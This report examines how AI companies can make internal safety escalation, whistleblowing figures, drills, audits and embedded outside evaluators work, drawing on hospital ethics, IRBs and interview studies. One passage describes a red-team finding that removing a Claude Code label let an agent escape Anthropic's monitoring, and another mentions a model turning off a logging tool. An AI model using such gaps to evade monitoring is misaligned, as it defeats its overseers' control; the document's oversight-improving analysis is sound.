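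Anthropic has come closest to disclosing how people use its channel. METR says in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that it asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about that risk report or anything it depended on, such as the published safety documentation for the Claude Opus 4 model. AIWI wants Anthropic to report such information regularly. This was a good question because a reviewer who relies on a company's account should want to know if the company's own staff dispute it. But it concerned only one report, and an answer that nobody had complained would have been hard to interpret without knowing whether staff knew they could complain.

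Anthropic already gives its board quarterly updates on reports about its Responsible Scaling Policy, so most of the figures presumably exist. The company would need to publish them carefully, because if it announced a single report in a quarter, colleagues might guess who had made it. It could combine several quarters or publish a range instead.

### When the figure becomes the goal

Compliance officers told NAVEX Global (2018) that many executive teams had a stated goal of receiving no reports. Executives could easily meet that goal by not telling employees about the hotline. A target for more reports would be little better, since managers could meet it by asking everyone to submit something trivial.

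Figures can be wrong even when nobody is trying to cheat. American regulators choose which institutional review boards (IRBs) to inspect partly by how many studies each one reviews, and the boards supply the numbers. GAO found that an organization with eight boards had entered their combined total for each board, overstating its work eightfold. Across the register, 96 organizations had entered identical figures for all of their boards, and HHS didn't check them.

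A published figure can also be falsely reassuring. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) warns that such systems may create a false impression of compliance in a company where misconduct is common. The paper uses laboratory experiments because evidence from real companies is scarce.

An AI company can make its figures harder to game by fixing their definitions before the year starts and by not basing managers' bonuses on them. It can also publish figures chosen so that gaming one makes another look worse. For example, a manager who dismisses cases to close them quickly will shorten the time to an answer, but a smaller share of cases will lead to a change and more reporters will appeal. Someone outside the reporting team should then check a sample of the cases behind the figures.

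### Drills and audits

In a drill, the company plants a problem with a known answer and tracks how people handle it. For example, it could give a volunteer on the testing team a set of session records in which the monitor misses the last two hours, and ask her to report them in the usual way. The reviewers would know that drills take place but not which reports are drills. If the report took no more than three days to reach someone who understood it, and it led to the right recommendation, the path worked that time.

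Ten successes in a row would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a path that fails in a quarter of drills would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time. This kind of drill also skips the first two steps, since the volunteer has already agreed to speak up. To test those steps, the company would have to plant the flaw without telling anyone on the team. That would be more realistic, but staff who later learned of it might feel the company had set a trap for them. The company should also end every drill before anyone delays a real release over it.

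Internal auditors can estimate how often staff stay silent about problems without planting any. They could take 20 problems that came to light some other way, such as through an accident or a customer's complaint, and ask who had known about each one beforehand. If staff had known about all 20 but reported only eight, the company could roughly estimate that people raise 40% of the problems they notice. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, but even that is more than the company could learn from a hotline log. For this to work, people would have to trust that they wouldn't get into trouble for admitting they had stayed silent.

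Internal auditors work for the company too, which is one reason to bring in outsiders. Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law's requirements include publishing a safety framework. An auditor could therefore catch a company that broke the law, but might say little about a weak framework that the company followed, or about an engineer's warning that led to no action, if no rule was broken.

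### Outsiders at the next desk

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside an AI company, with roughly the same access to systems, documents and employees as the company's own risk staff. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors already station people on site.

Two trials suggest that it can work. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The monitoring covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting to remove the label let an agent escape monitoring entirely. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. These flaws closely resemble the engineer's, and METR judged that some would have been very hard to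 spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

The other trial followed the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI but couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could also redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the work. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has promised them ongoing access.

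Charnock and colleagues want the evaluators to have continuous access and to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details but not findings it merely disliked. Where continuous access isn't yet possible, they recommend regular reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents. They also discuss unannounced visits, which would make it harder for the company to tidy up beforehand but would cost more to arrange. To keep the evaluators independent, they propose that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, rotate, and observe a waiting period before joining the company.

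The evaluators would have their own escalation path. They would first take a finding to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). If the response was inadequate or the problem was especially serious, they could go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. In exceptional cases they could go to a government body, though Charnock and colleagues expect companies to resist this while the assessments are voluntary. Charnock and colleagues don't specify how serious a problem must be to move up a level. They also recognize that the senior employee may have reasons to play down a finding, which is a real risk at Anthropic if the RSO approved the release in question.

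Embedded evaluators could also examine the company's own escalation path, although the proposal concentrates on monitoring, security and the models' behavior. They could pick closed cases at random, run drills, and talk to staff. Charnock and colleagues mention that employees may reveal concerns in interviews that they haven't raised with management, and they list this as a difficulty. For measuring how much goes unreported, however, those concerns are the most valuable thing an interview could produce. Suppose two of the four people who open the raw records told an evaluator that they knew the monitor stopped early, and the company's log contained no report of it. The evaluator could then show the company which step to fix, but would have to do so without revealing who the two employees were.

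## How far do the lessons carry over to AI companies?

Lessons from hospitals, review boards and compliance departments can only suggest what might go wrong at an AI company. More direct evidence comes from people whose job is to find problems with AI products inside technology companies.

### Ethics workers in 2022 and 2023

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked or had worked on responsible AI at large technology and consulting firms. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 American AI ethics professionals at eight companies, conducted between February and July 2023. Both studies are now dated, and their interviewees mostly worked on problems such as biased or toxic outputs, not on severe risks from the most capable models.

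Members of an institutional review board (IRB) would recognize the ethics staff's complaints. Product teams often consulted the staff only after training a model and shortly before launching it. One scientist, who joined a high-priority launch three months before its release, summarized the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company already had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

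Ethics staff could measure a problem fairly freely, because measuring it didn't delay anyone's work. They had much less power to get it fixed, so they relied on persuasion. One worker interviewed by Ali and colleagues rarely said "ethics" or "fairness" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Another tried to find out who had the most influence on each team. A third needed engineers' help but worried about messaging them too often, much as IRB members feared losing researchers' trust by policing them. Frequent reorganizations then broke up these relationships; one intern had three bosses in three months.

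Some colleagues didn't know whom to consult. Ali's team also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. This is a tiny sample of acquaintances, but the finding is similar to the one in San Diego, where some nurses didn't know about their hospital's ethics service.

Legal requirements were the most effective way to force action. A participant told Ahlawat and colleagues that one lawyer who called something a regulatory requirement could override any number of unhappy executives. But relying on the law also narrowed which problems got fixed. A product manager said that if a fairness problem carried no legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get it done. A compliance department that looks only for broken rules will likewise miss problems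 that don't break any.

### What later studies found

Companies have become more organized since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025 and finds more specialized jobs, more routine testing and more oversight boards. Yet more than 120 of the studies, including recent ones, mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Some practitioners fear that it will turn into box-checking.

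We can't infer from the number of papers how many companies have the problem. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and people who do ethics work have an interest in saying that it needs more money. Only two of the 161 used controlled experiments. The review shows that the complaints have persisted, but not how many bad products the new boards have stopped.

Late testing is also a problem in China. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people there involved in red teaming, which means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. Testing often took place just before public release. One outside tester said a company's leaders wanted the defenders to win, so they were furious at his team's attacks and ordered the team to stop.

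Better forms may not help if people don't think the forms concern them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) began as an effort to improve one organization's templates and checklists, but concluded from observations of the organization's meetings in 2023 that practitioners' resistance was the more pressing problem.

Comparable studies of safety reviewers at frontier AI companies are hard to find. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 people, including 11 current or former researchers from such companies, but it covers automated AI research, not how employers handle warnings. Recruiting is part of the difficulty. Field and colleagues invited 182 people to get 25 interviews. Ali's team contacted more than 150, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from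 company lawyers. The people who feel least free to talk are probably missing from both studies.

### Company policy instead of law

Federal rules stop an institution from approving research that its institutional review board has rejected, but most reviewers at AI companies have only the power their company gives them, which the company can take back.

*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) offers some evidence that review boards have more power in industries that are already strictly regulated. It draws on interviews with 17 people who worked with AI or data science, eight of whom had a board that reviewed algorithms. Five of the six boards in health care and finance could approve or stop a project, but the only board at a technology company and the only one in government had no decision-making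 power. Health care and finance already had strict regulation, so a new board could join a system that people were used to obeying. An AI company may have to build that habit from scratch.

California's SB 53 helps a little. It requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house (*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026). An engineer can point to that description if the company skips the review, but the law doesn't give the reviewers a veto.

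The advantage of company policy is speed. An AI company could change a bad rule this week, without waiting for a legislature.

### A model keeps changing

Researchers need approval before they change a study protocol, so an IRB knows what it has approved. A model changes throughout training, and again when the company fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools. Staff may also use it for months before the public does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that fields such as aviation and nuclear power strictly control how people handle dangerous products before those products reach the market, and that AI companies lack comparably robust controls on internal use.

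A single review before release is therefore a poor fit, but reviewing every change would be impractical. If a company updated a model every two weeks and a full review took ten days, the reviewers would have little time for anything else. Companies should decide in advance which changes require a new review, such as the addition of internet access or a sharp rise in the model's scores on tests of a dangerous ability.

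In other ways, software is easier to review than a clinical trial. Reviewers can run the same test many times on exact copies of a model, and the company can go back to an earlier version.

OpenAI took advantage of this in a version of its Preparedness Framework quoted by Stelling and colleagues. It gave safety drills a lower priority and shifted its attention to continuous red teaming of its safeguards. This makes sense for a model that keeps changing. But red teaming the safeguards doesn't test whether an engineer's warning would reach anyone, so the company would still need drills for its escalation path.

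### Few disasters to learn from

American hospitals handle tens of thousands of ethics consultations a year, so an ethicist can learn from past disputes like the one she is handling. AI companies have fewer cases to learn from, because severe AI harms are rare and some of the most feared have never happened. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. Even if a company had released 30 models without a disaster, the risk per release could still be almost 10% at the 95% confidence level, assuming each release carried the same independent risk.

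Ethics workers ran into this problem with much milder harms. Ali's team interviewed an intern who had to look for proof that leaving a feature unchanged would cost the company more than restricting it. He never saw evidence that strong. Reviewers who must prove a harm before it happens will usually lose the argument. For severe risks, it therefore makes more sense to require a launch's supporters to show that the danger is acceptably low.

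Studying near misses can partly make up for the lack of disasters. The two records in which the model turned off a logging tool would help train future reviewers, even if the explanation turned out to be harmless. However, reviewers who study only near misses may learn to spot familiar problems but overlook a new one.

### Competition, secrecy and shares

Researchers were able to compare 22 IRBs by sending them the same flawed protocols. It would be much harder to give five AI companies the same safety concern and publish how each responded. More disclosure would help, though *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining themselves closely. Outside evaluators could reduce that risk by studying the details in confidence and publishing their main findings.

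Secrecy is also a problem inside companies. A manager told Ahlawat's team that product teams sometimes kept release dates secret, which made it hard to start time-consuming fixes early enough. The OpenAI framework quoted by Stelling and colleagues partly addresses this by letting employees request a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An engineer could use the summary to check whether the group knew about the gap in the monitoring.

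Competition also gives AI companies more reason than hospitals to avoid delay. A hospital rarely falls behind its competitors because an ethicist asked for another day, but an AI company might. This is a reason to put some requirements in law, where they bind the company's competitors too.

Employees who own shares in an AI company can personally lose money from delays, a risk hospital ethicists don't normally face. In principle, shares could also make employees more careful, because they would lose money if an accident ruined the company. But an accident that mostly hurt outsiders might cost shareholders fairly little.

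Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) reports a suggestion from Ali's interviews to pay product teams a bonus when they make a product less biased or cancel one with a serious problem. This wouldn't bias the reviewers, because the money would go to the people under review. But a small bonus is unlikely to change the mind of someone who expects to lose far more in share value from a delay.

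### When experts disagree about the danger

AI experts may disagree about whether a danger exists at all, whereas doctors and families, who often disagree about whether to continue a treatment, can usually agree that the patient is ill. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the researchers disagreed about when it might happen, and the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies. They were also split on whether regulators should set "red lines," though almost all favored more transparency.

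A company therefore can't always judge a warning by whether it is right, because people may not find out until long after the decision. The engineer's concern is easier to check than most, since reviewers can find out within days whether the monitor missed the last hours of a session. It would take them much longer to learn whether a model that speeds up AI research will lead to a loss of control. For a concern like that, they can ask what evidence would change the decision-makers' minds and whether the company could reverse the decision later.

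Clinical ethics consultation, which often deals with disagreements that no rule can settle, is a better guide here than compliance.

### Are IRBs a poor model for AI?

The main criticism is that IRBs look for the wrong harms. *Broadening the Ethical Scope* (Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss, 2022) points out that IRBs protect the people in a study, while many of AI's risks fall on everyone else. Under federal rules, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects" of applying what researchers learn. An IRB that followed this rule when reviewing a model that could help someone build a weapon might ask only whether the testers had consented.

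Many AI projects never reach an IRB. Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* describes a widely used algorithm that underestimated the future health needs of Black patients. No IRB oversaw it because hospitals used it to manage care, not for research. None of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed considered IRBs sufficient for governing AI. Some noted that data projects are often exempt from review and that IRBs aren't designed for the long-term monitoring that a deployed system needs.

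Defenders can reply that these are mostly objections to an IRB's legal remit, which an AI company doesn't have to copy. Phoebe Friesen, a bioethicist quoted by Relias Media, and her colleagues suggest choosing what to review based on its risk and uncertainty, not on whether it counts as research. They also want reviewers to have clear authority, because many of the boards technology companies have set up are advisory and hidden from the public.

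*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites IRBs as a precedent for giving institutions a veto over military uses of AI research. The paper proposes limiting the veto to dangers defined in advance and allowing appeals. Its argument that ethics reviews without power can substitute for action fits the interview studies well. But its mathematical model assumes that a veto makes responsibility fully enforceable, so the model isn't evidence that a veto would work.

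According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), surveys suggest that people generally see IRBs as useful and necessary. This doesn't show that IRBs prevent harm.

A more promising approach keeps the IRB's compulsory review but changes what reviewers consider. At Stanford, Levi and colleagues helped create an Ethics and Society Review for AI research. Applicants to a large grant program must describe their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines then discusses the plan with them, and the program releases the money only when the process is complete. In surveys and interviews reported in *ESR* (2021), 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

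The researchers were judging the effect on their own work, and none of them was ten days from a product launch. Still, the timing is worth copying. An AI company could hold back the computing power for a large training run until the team has answered the reviewers' questions. The reviewers would then have some leverage months before the release, when changing the monitor would be much easier.

### Which lessons carry over best?

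This ranking orders the lessons from most to least transferable to AI companies. The order is a judgment, and it does not indicate how strong the original evidence was.

| | Lesson | Why it does or doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make sure staff know the route, and answer those who use it | People stay silent for similar reasons in hospitals and technology companies, and a company can act without a new law |
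| 2 | Begin the review while plans are easy to change | Late review is a problem for IRBs and AI companies alike, but a changing model needs later reviews too |
| 3 | Examine the raw evidence, not only the applicant's summary | An AI company can send session records to reviewers automatically, though reading them takes time |
| 4 | Keep reviewers' pay and careers separate from the launch | The conflict is similar, but shares make it more expensive to remove |
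| 5 | Let reviewers refuse | The law protects an IRB's refusal, while a company can rewrite its own policy |
| 6 | Rely on past cases and a good track record | Severe AI harms are too rare or too new |

The second lesson needs some caution, given that early ethics consultation made no measurable difference in the San Francisco trial.

The fifth lesson ranks low because reviewers at an AI company lack the legal backing that makes an IRB's refusal binding, not because the power to refuse matters less. A company could partly make up for this by requiring its board to approve any change to the reviewers' powers.

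An AI company can't apply even the first lesson just by copying a hospital's intranet page. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating safety culture as a component that a company can install with predictable results. It describes culture as what allows a junior pilot to override a senior one when safety demands it. In one afternoon, an AI company can tell every engineer how to report a concern, but they may not believe they are allowed to delay a launch until they see a colleague do it and keep her job.
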